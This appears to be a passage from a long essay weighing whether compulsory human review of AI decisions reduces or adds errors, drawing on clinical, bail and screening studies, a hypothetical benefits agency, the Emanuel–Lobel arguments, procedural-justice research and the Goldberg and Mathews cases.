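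The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when he had not seen it and about 25 per cent when he had, but his accuracy did not measurably change. The formula alone would have been harsher, requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble, especially non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Whether the judge did better than the formula depended on how the errors were weighed. For violent crime, his decisions did less harm if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least about a third as much as releasing someone who then offended. For missed court dates, an unnecessary demand had to count at least about 1.6 times as much as releasing someone who then failed to appear. Below those weights, the comparison was inconclusive.

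These interim data come from one county and cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, but the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions. A 2026 model might well do better than Llama 3, but no model can distinguish two defendants whose recorded facts are identical, whereas a judge also sees them in court. The study shows that an institution cannot assume its system is better than a person just because rules usually outperform people elsewhere. It does not show what happens when a person reviews a better system, since neither the formula nor Llama 3 proved better than the judge.

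### Doctors and language models

Doctors who use language models have often done worse than the models on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

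Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused those cases and the scoring scheme to test whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. Seventy American doctors each had an hour for up to six cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own assessment and then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and doctors who wrote down their own answers first scored 82 per cent after revising them. Doctors with only ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent.

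The model alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' score. That comparison includes only 30 answers from the model, so there could still be a modest gap. If there was no gap, involving the doctors would have gained nothing for a hospital that looked only at accuracy. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial. Experience may also have helped, because 32 per cent of the earlier participants had never used generative AI before, compared with 8 per cent of these. The advice did not always help. When doctors answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

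*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in Pakistan that tested how bad advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with sound recommendations. If the whole loss fell on the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

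The training evidently did not protect the doctors from the flawed advice. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with that advice than they would have with none. Half of the recommendations contained errors, which is also far more than an institution would tolerate. Rarer errors would affect fewer patients, but each might be harder to catch if the doctors had come to rely on the model.

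### Hospitals and screening programmes

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. A written case gives the doctor the relevant facts, but a real patient may leave out the most important one. Studies from working hospitals are therefore valuable, but they rarely include all three comparisons.

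In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the program flagged at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully; the rejection rate is consistent with either explanation. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on who was on duty.

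*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors were not adopting the chatbot's text directly, but the same result would be expected if the doctors had largely ignored the chatbot.

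Some of the strongest evidence that AI support helps doctors comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Sánchez adds that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by about 44 per cent. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, Sánchez notes.

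The trial shows that radiologists with AI did better than a larger number of radiologists without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial doesn't show how the program would have done by itself. A third group in which the program alone decided whom to recall would have shown whether the remaining radiologists made the results more or less accurate. Sánchez also describes a trial of a program that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The program found 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease, but the trial cannot show whether a specialist's check would have improved those figures.

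### Arrangements that make review work better

A common proposal is for reviewers to form their own opinion before seeing the system's. This should reduce automation bias, but it may make them more attached to a wrong answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the model's opinion first did as well overall as those who answered first, and 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The order also affected the model. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48 per cent of the time when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, and 3 per cent of the time when the model had gone first. An institution that wants two independent opinions should therefore record both before sharing either.

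The evidence is stronger for sending people only the uncertain cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of a system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants made less effort when the system was confident, but they also overrode it too often, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy let the system decide where it was confident and sent the rest to people. Under that policy, showing people the system's predictions added almost nothing.

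The arithmetic of review explains why this works. Suppose the agency's system is confident about 80,000 claims and unsure about 20,000, and the caseworkers have the same skill as before, correcting 25 per cent of wrong outputs and spoiling about 2.7 per cent of right ones. The figures are rounded to the nearest ten:

| | Confident claims | Unsure claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
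| Errors by the system alone | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors that caseworkers correct | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Right decisions that they spoil | 2,070 | 430 | 2,500 |
| Errors after review | 3,570 | 3,430 | 7,000 |

If caseworkers reviewed only the claims the system is unsure about, the agency would make 5,430 errors, fewer than with full review or with none. The caseworkers are no better than before, but the claims they review now have only four right outputs for every wrong one, instead of nearly 16. The gain depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its errors, and it would shrink if the claims that are hard for the system are also hard for caseworkers.

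Fewer cases may also help reviewers stay alert. If the system is wrong 6 per cent of the time, a caseworker who checks 20 claims a day meets more than one error a day. If it is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time, she meets about one every eight working days. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in work summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that keeping reviewers attentive costs more as errors become rarer, so an employer might reasonably prefer a less reliable system, or none. Bastani and Cachon recommend systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

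The person and the system could also split the work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. The benefits agency could let the system check dates and contribution records while a caseworker assesses the medical evidence.

Feedback may affect accuracy as much as the division of labour does. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Without feedback, people working with a system that explained its output did worse than the better of person or system alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, they did somewhat better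 (*g* = 0.3), but this estimate rests on only 24 results and its range includes zero. No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so the link is only a correlation. A causal effect is plausible, though, because people are unlikely to learn when to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong.

Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of doctors who routinely used AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopy. After they began using AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma without its help fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A single study of this design cannot rule out other causes, but if the loss is real, a comparison in a system's first month will overstate how well its reviewers perform later.

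None of these experiments involved people claiming benefits, and feedback is especially hard to arrange for benefits decisions. A caseworker who overrides the system usually hears no more about the claim unless the claimant appeals. The agency could have a panel decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the system's or the caseworker's decisions, and tell caseworkers the results. The panel would also make mistakes, but the agency could use its decisions to estimate how many errors caseworkers correct and how many they introduce.

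## The argument that compulsory review knowingly causes harm

When reviewers make a good system less accurate, a rule that requires their review costs some people the right decision. Critics of compulsory review go further and say that whoever imposes such a rule does wrong. Their argument has five premises:

1. The system makes fewer errors than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. Compulsory review adds more errors than it removes.
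3. Whoever imposes the rule knows this.
4. Anyone who knowingly chooses the procedure with more errors needs a reason weighty enough to give to the people it decides wrongly about.
5. The usual reasons for review are not weighty enough.

If all five premises are true, nobody should impose compulsory review. Premise 2 implies that dropping review would reduce errors, and premise 1 rules out handing the work back to people instead. Studies could in principle settle whether premises 1 to 3 hold for a particular office. Premises 4 and 5 are moral claims, which someone could reject while accepting all the facts.

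### Who the extra errors fall on

In the invented benefits agency, review raises the number of errors from 6,000 to 7,000 whether caseworkers correct 1,500 errors and make 2,500 or correct 2,000 and make 3,000, but the busier caseworkers harm more people. Suppose they are the busier kind, and that their changes divide like this:

| | System alone | Errors corrected | Errors added | After review |
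|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Wrongful awards | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| All errors | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

Review produces a net 1,000 extra errors, but they don't fall on a specific group of 1,000 people. Among people who qualify, caseworker review causes 2,000 to lose a benefit they would otherwise have received and 1,500 to receive one they would otherwise have been denied.

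The agency would struggle to justify review to one of the 2,000. It cannot tell her that review made a correct decision more likely, because across all claimants review made one less likely. It can truthfully say that a caseworker read her file, but the caseworker's decision is why she has no income. A better answer is that the same rule saved 1,500 others from wrongful refusal, since that benefit is of the same kind as her loss. But without review, the agency would have refused 500 fewer people who qualify. So any adequate answer has to appeal to something other than deciding claims correctly.

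### Emanuel and colleagues on medicine

The main recent statement of the argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla, who both have business interests in AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that language models already outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases.

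They cite several results for premise 1. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians gave favourable ratings to 97 per cent of the attempts by Google's AMIE program to draw out a patient's complaints, and to 50 per cent of human doctors' attempts. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft program was right about four times as often as doctors, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a difficult case. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, and in more than 56 days under standard care. Most of the studies predate reasoning models, so they probably understate what current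 AI can do with a written case.

For premise 2 the essay relies mainly on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding a person to a system that outperformed them lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. The second finding is too weak to support the premise, because a team that performs only as well as the AI wastes a doctor's time but doesn't harm patients.

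Emanuel expects the harm to appear as AI improves. Southwick (2026), in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes his example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the benefits agency, such a system would make 100 errors a year. Even a caseworker who caught all of them would do more harm than good if she overturned more than about one correct decision in a thousand. Emanuel and his co-authors add that highly trained experts are especially prone to override better advice, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skills.

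They also caution that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, and epocrates quotes their conclusion that its superiority "is unsettling but seems probable". Their claim is therefore partly a prediction, while premise 3 is about what a lawmaker knows now.

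Two of the four authors stand to gain if readers agree. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, which made the o3 model. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's main claim plausible, replies that most JAMA essays are written by people who profit from what they recommend, and would welcome a rebuttal from someone with no such interest. These interests do not make the cited results wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at how the authors chose those results.

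### Lobel's right to automation

Lobel argues that where AI outperforms people, the law should do more than drop review. It should give people a right to demand AI, oblige institutions to use it, and sometimes prohibit human intervention. This goes further than Huq, who proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Lobel also thinks the idea has roots in existing law, because duties of care already refer to state-of-the-art safety.

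Self-driving trucks are one of Lobel's main examples. In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in each truck. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the argument that a driver who could override the truck might make it less safe. Lobel also cites a rule that lets airliners fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough, and presents it as an established rule for keeping humans out of the loop. Pilots stay in the cockpit, though, so the example shows that a law can assign one task to a machine while keeping a person for others.

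Lobel complains that legislators count the risks of adopting AI and ignore the downsides of not adopting it. A fair comparison would assess humans and AI on accuracy, access, opacity, how easily failures come to light, how they learn and who is liable. Lobel points out that people are opaque too, and that they overestimate their own accuracy. Lobel also thinks that requiring a human final decision-maker teaches the public to fear AI irrationally. If that is right, popular support for such a rule may partly result from the rule itself.

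Some of Lobel's other examples support something weaker than a duty to remove people. In one, child welfare tools improved caseworkers' decisions, which supports giving caseworkers advice. Lobel also says that risk scores reduce racial bias in criminal justice, but the bail formula in Dane County would have been harsher than the judge, especially towards non-white defendants. A duty to use the better decision-maker would have to be specific to a place and a task, and someone would have to keep checking which was better.

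### Doubts about the system's accuracy

The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, objects that the studies in the JAMA essay mostly measure steps in care, such as choosing a test, rather than whether patients got better. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI program that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial did not test AI alone, but it shows that clinicians can do better on such measures without their patients doing better. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol also called the claim that AI may outperform doctors unproven, because the studies did not examine real-world medicine.

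This objection is weaker for benefits claims, because a correct ruling is itself what the claimant is owed, whereas a diagnosis matters for its effect on the patient's health. But it is hard to find out which benefits rulings are correct.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts. He doubted that patients could supply those facts themselves, citing an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople consulted it than when it received the written case. Wachter published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who say that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms and that one of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a bad headache. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and then recommended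 treatment. Doctors who saw the same patients made worse recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its recommendations.

That study is the closest this dispute has to a real-world test of premise 2. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, notes that it covered simple complaints in a virtual urgent care service and that the experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases because its confidence was too low, so even this service would need a person for about one patient in five.

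A reader commenting on Prasad's post suggests that doctors seem to add so little in experiments because whoever wrote the case has already checked the facts, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one trying to find out whether the record is true. The reader describes seeing a real record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The JAMA essay cites chess as a precedent because programs eventually outplayed even teams of people and programs, but a chess program always has the correct positions of the pieces.

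Premise 1 can also be true on average but false for a particular group. The system might, for example, wrongly decide 24 per cent of claims from the tenth of claimants who have rare illnesses. If caseworkers get 10 per cent of every kind of claim wrong, those 10,000 people are better off with a caseworker. An agency that gave their claims to caseworkers and the rest to the system would make 4,600 errors, fewer than if it used the system alone, but it would have to identify the group first.

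A rare breakdown is harder to detect in advance. Caseworkers make scattered mistakes, but a faulty software update could make the system refuse thousands of people for the same bad reason. If such a fault caused 20,000 wrongful refusals once in ten years, the system alone would make 80,000 errors over the decade. With review there would be 70,000, provided caseworkers caught the fault at once. In an ordinary year, the system alone would then look more accurate, even though it would make more errors over the decade.

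Evidence from medicine suggests that reviewers might not catch a breakdown. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study of 457 American clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model than when they worked unaided. An agency worried about breakdowns might do better to monitor its daily refusal rate. Emanuel himself accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline, but regular practice without the system would maintain those skills as well as reviewing every case would.

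### Better ways to organise review

Premise 2 is about a particular rule, and a different rule might not add errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) urge policymakers to choose what role a person will play instead of carelessly adding a person. They call the mistake of adding a person to make up for a machine's shortcomings the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering phrase about what men and machines are each "better at".

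In the benefits agency, caseworkers change 2,500 proposed awards into refusals, and 2,000 of those changes are wrong. They also change 2,500 proposed refusals into awards, and 1,500 of those changes are right. If they checked only proposed refusals, there would be 2,500 wrongful refusals and 3,000 wrongful awards, a total of 5,500 errors compared with the system's 6,000, and a person would still review every proposed refusal. This result depends on the invented figures. In a real office, caseworkers might be wrong more often than right in both directions, and then checking refusals would also add errors.

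The remedy also has to work under ordinary conditions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports Price's view that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded settings, have little room for careful oversight. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. If she accepts the flag, the patient may get unnecessary care. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she exposes the patient to harm if the tool was right. An incentive like this leads reviewers to accept too many of the AI's recommendations, so review may fail to catch errors even where it adds few.

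A defender of compulsory review can therefore deny premise 2 only for a form of review that studies have shown to work, and only until the system's next upgrade.

### What a lawmaker knows and causes

Premise 3 is easier to establish for one agency than for a legislature, because an agency can have a panel recheck a sample of its claims. A legislature writing one rule for every hospital or benefits office knows mainly that review lowers accuracy on average in experiments, and those results vary widely. Emanuel and Baker-Butler estimate that there are about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, but Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose.

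Lawmakers who refuse to allow real-world tests of medical AI cannot excuse compulsory review by saying its harm was unknown, because the rule itself helps to keep them ignorant. Where the law requires a doctor to approve every decision, hospitals cannot easily find out how the AI would have done alone. Emanuel blames the shortage of real-world tests on missing rules about liability, payment and regulation. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to discuss assessing medical AI in a similar way to doctors, which might produce some of the missing evidence.

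A lawmaker who knows about the extra errors may seem either to cause them or merely to allow them, depending on what the rule replaced. This might seem to matter, because many people think that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. If caseworkers used to decide every claim, with 10,000 errors, and a new law permits the system only under review, errors fall to 7,000 and the lawmaker seems only to have passed up a further improvement. If the system already decides alone, with 6,000 errors, and a new law adds review, errors rise to 7,000 and the lawmaker seems to have caused the increase. The rule and the number of errors are the same in both cases, so a claimant who is refused because a caseworker overrode a correct proposal would have reason to doubt that the order of events makes much difference to what she is owed.

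The distinction is weaker for a state than for a bystander. A bystander may have no duty to help a stranger, but the benefits agency has taken on the job of deciding claims and has a duty to decide them well. This does not mean that an agency wrongs people whenever it could afford a better system or more staff, because a limited budget is often a good reason not to spend more. But that reason does not justify keeping compulsory review, since dropping it would save money. Legislators cannot claim to be uninvolved either, because law already regularly affects whether people stay in the loop, as Crootof and colleagues point out.

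The fact that caseworkers make the mistakes does not remove the lawmaker's responsibility either. She does not intend the mistakes, but premise 4 concerns foreseen harm, whether or not it is intended, and she foresees these errors as a regular result of the rule. Lawmakers may also be tempted to choose review for the wrong reason. Emanuel observes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine, so a lawmaker may escape blame for errors that reviewers add and be blamed for errors that the system makes alone. A refused claimant could not accept this as a justification for review.

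Even so, premise 4 allows that some losses of accuracy are justified. To protect people's rights, courts in some countries exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally, knowing that some guilty defendants will go free. The defendant gains from that kind of error, but when a benefits office accepts more errors, some of them deny claimants money they have a right to.

### People who cannot be named in advance

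When the legislature passes the rule, nobody knows which claimants it will harm, only that it raises a qualified claimant's chance of wrongful refusal from 8 to 9 per cent. People often accept small extra risks for other goods, and a claimant might think that having a person look at her claim was worth the extra percentage point of risk. On this view, the lawmaker owes each claimant a justification for the risk she runs, but owes no separate justification to those who are wrongly refused.

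This answer has two problems. Claimants cannot opt out of compulsory review, and its risks and benefits differ between them. If caseworkers help people with rare illnesses and harm the rest, a claimant with a common illness takes on a risk mostly for other people's benefit.

The harmed claimants also do not stay anonymous for long. The agency's records would list the 2,500 people whose proposed award a caseworker changed to a refusal. The agency could not tell which 2,000 of them qualified, but if it had measured its reviewers' accuracy, it would know that each of those refusals had an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. An official who kept sending the refusal letters could no longer say that the victims were only a statistic. The records would also list the people whose refusal a caseworker changed to an award, who would have their own complaint if the agency had dropped review. So it matters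 little that no one can name the victims beforehand. The lawmaker has to compare the complaints of people harmed by review with those of people harmed by its absence, and in the running case the first group is larger.

### The reasons that remain

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and publishes JAMA, opposes the essay's conclusion. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted the position that AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously, and opposed replacing a doctor's review with AI when insurers decide what to cover. An insurer saves money by refusing treatment, so a system that applied the insurer's rules accurately might still serve patients badly, though a doctor working for the insurer would not necessarily protect them either.

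The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) sets out responsibilities that the AMA expects to outlast any change in technology. Doctors are to keep patients' trust and provide the judgement and accountability "that technology alone cannot". Part of this is a claim about results, which future studies may refute, but the claim about accountability does not depend on results. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a similar argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that someone must weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and own the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. The AMA, like the Khoslas, has an interest in the answer, in its case because its members' work is at stake.

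Wachter thinks the JAMA essay neglects what doctors give patients besides diagnosis and treatment choices, and compares doctors to doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen does not kill anyone. They compare supervised medical AI to cars with automatic safety features and a human driver, which they say kill 70 per cent more people than Waymo's driverless taxis would. In reply to a related worry, Prasad argues that the person who consoles a patient need not also choose the chemotherapy, so a nurse with a good bedside manner could visit while AI handled the decisions.

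This reply works only for goods that a person can provide without power over the decision. Some goods require that power, such as having a claim judged by someone who can be persuaded, or by someone who must answer for the result. Premise 5 is true only if no good that requires this power is worth the wrong decisions that review adds. Counting errors is not enough to decide this, and neither is listing responsibilities without the harm that comes with them. It remains open whether any process value is weighty enough to offer as a reason to a claimant who qualified and whose claim the system got right, but whom a caseworker refused.

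## Being heard

An agency that has wrongly refused a claimant might still be able to tell her that it heard her out first. Voice is the chance to put one's case to whoever decides. If the woman with multiple sclerosis, whom the medical examiner saw on a good day, speaks to a caseworker, she may influence the result, supply evidence that the file lacked, and gain recognition as someone whose account of her own life counts.

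Being heard can provide better evidence, influence over the decision, or recognition, and a claimant can have one of these without the others. A claimant who mentions that she has gone back to full-time work supplies evidence that makes a correct decision more likely, but she loses the benefit. An articulate claimant may talk a caseworker into an award she has no right to, which is influence without better evidence. A claimant who speaks after the agency has made a final decision can hope only for recognition. Compulsory review need not provide any of the three, because a caseworker can check 20 files a day without speaking to a single claimant.

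The agency's error count already includes any effect a conversation has on results, so recognition is the only remaining reason to accept extra errors. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people value recognition for its own sake.

### Experiments on voice

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker collected the first experiments in their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*. In one, students played a business game, and some of them then stood trial for spying on a rival company. In some trials each side's own lawyer presented its evidence, while in others a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. The students tended to rate the trials with opposing lawyers as fairer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want control over what the decider hears, even when they can't control the decision. They thought people wanted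 this control mainly to get a fair result.

Robert Folger brought the word "voice" into this research in 1977. In his experiment a manager divided the pay for a task, and only some workers could tell him how they thought he should divide it. Those who could tended to judge the arrangement fairer, but perhaps only because they thought speaking would get them more money.

In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value giving their opinion only because it might influence the decision. They asked 179 students to do a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect.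 This is the best laboratory evidence that people value being heard apart from any influence it gives them, although the students had far less at stake than a claimant whose income depends on the decision.

A later pair of studies, *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), randomly varied how much influence people expected their self-appraisal to have on the mark for a written assignment. People who felt that the marker appreciated their views were more likely to judge the process just. The studies did not randomly assign this feeling, so people may have felt more appreciated because they already thought the process fair.

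In a review of research on fairness at work, Cropanzano (2001) gives three explanations of why people care about fair treatment: it serves their interests, it shows them where they stand with others, and they think it is morally right. Recognition best fits the second explanation. The third would explain why people also object when strangers are treated unfairly.

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* studied these ideas outside the laboratory. In 1984 Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, like those against speeding and littering. He interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought officials had used fair procedures were more likely to accept the officials' authority, and those who accepted it reported obeying the law more often. The answers were self-reported, and law-abiding people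 may remember officials more kindly, so the survey cannot prove that fair hearings cause obedience.

Fair procedure seems to do less to make people satisfied with the result itself. In a 1985 study by Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw, the perceived fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with it as the perceived fairness of the procedure. A claimant who had her say may think better of the agency and still be angry that it refused her claim.

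### Goldberg and Mathews

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much of a hearing New York owed welfare recipients before stopping their benefits. When a caseworker thought a recipient no longer qualified, the recipient could send a written statement to a senior official but could not meet that official. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing came only later.

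The Court held that the city had to hear people before it stopped their payments, because losing the payments could take away "the very means by which to live" while they waited for a decision. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, and a letter did not let them adjust their argument to the points that seemed to matter to the official. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. The Court required the city to let recipients speak and question hostile witnesses before an impartial decision-maker, who had to give reasons.

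Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way on disability benefits. The agency had sent Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and written to him with its reasons for thinking that his disability had ended. He replied in writing, and it stopped his payments. The Court held that he had no right to an oral hearing first, and weighed three factors:

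1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

This comes close to requiring a safeguard when *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *r* is the reduction in the risk of a wrongful loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the safeguard for each person. The Court did not make this calculation, and its factors leave room for judgement. It thought *L* was smaller than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It accepted, though, that someone wrongly cut off could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. It thought *r* was small because the decision rested mostly on doctors' written reports.

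The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for appealed reconsideration decisions and 3.3 per cent overall. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because people could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argues that the Court in *Mathews* concentrated on questions of technique when it should have considered the different values that due process might serve. He developed the point in a 1985 book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*, which Cass (1986) reviewed under the same title. Mashaw calls the *Mathews* approach a "model of competence" because it looks for the procedure with the lowest total cost of errors.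 The alternative is a model of "dignitary values", in which procedures show respect for people by being open, rational and consistent and by letting them take part.

*Goldberg* does not follow the second model, because the Court gave the hearing "one function only", which was to protect recipients from wrongly losing their benefits. It also weighed their interest against the government's costs. The opinion does mention a national commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons", but as a reason to pay welfare without interruption. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ less in theory than in what the Court thought a hearing would add and what a mistake would do to someone with no other income. Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, complained that nothing in this kind of balancing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be", and the Court soon struck a different balance in *Mathews*.

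Mashaw's objection is also a little too strong if it means that *Mathews* lets accuracy settle everything. The U.S. Supreme Court started from the rule that the state must give some form of hearing before it finally takes away a benefit. Eldridge could still have had a hearing after his payments stopped. The Court used the three factors to decide what process he was owed before they stopped, so his basic right to a hearing did not depend on those factors.

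According to Cass, Mashaw admits that the dignitary model provides no formula for resolving cases and that judges have no clear advantage in weighing competing claims to respect. Cass finds the attempt to turn the model into a workable test the least successful part of Mashaw's book. *Giving Substance to Process* mentions a simpler idea, that a decision is arbitrary by definition if the people affected had no part in making it. This avoids the weighing, but it does not settle whether filling in a form counts as taking part.

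### The benefits agency under the Mathews test

Both cases concerned people who were already receiving payments. The invented agency decides new claims, but it can weigh the same factors. Compulsory review raises a qualified claimant's risk of wrongful refusal from 8 to 9 per cent, so *r* is negative. The more a claimant needs the money, the stronger the case against review, and dropping review would save the agency money. Compulsory review therefore fails the *Mathews* test.

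A hearing before refusal may do better. The system marks 52,000 claims for refusal, 4,000 of them wrongly. Suppose the agency offers each claimant a conversation with a caseworker who can change the result, and 10,000 accept, of whom 1,500 qualify. The caseworkers correctly award benefit to 900 people and wrongly award it to 300. Total errors fall from 6,000 to 5,400, and a qualified claimant's risk of wrongful refusal falls from 8 to 6.2 per cent. The agency holds about 11 conversations for each wrongful refusal it prevents, which cost little compared with a disabled person's income for a year. The results would be worse if claimants could easily charm the caseworkers.

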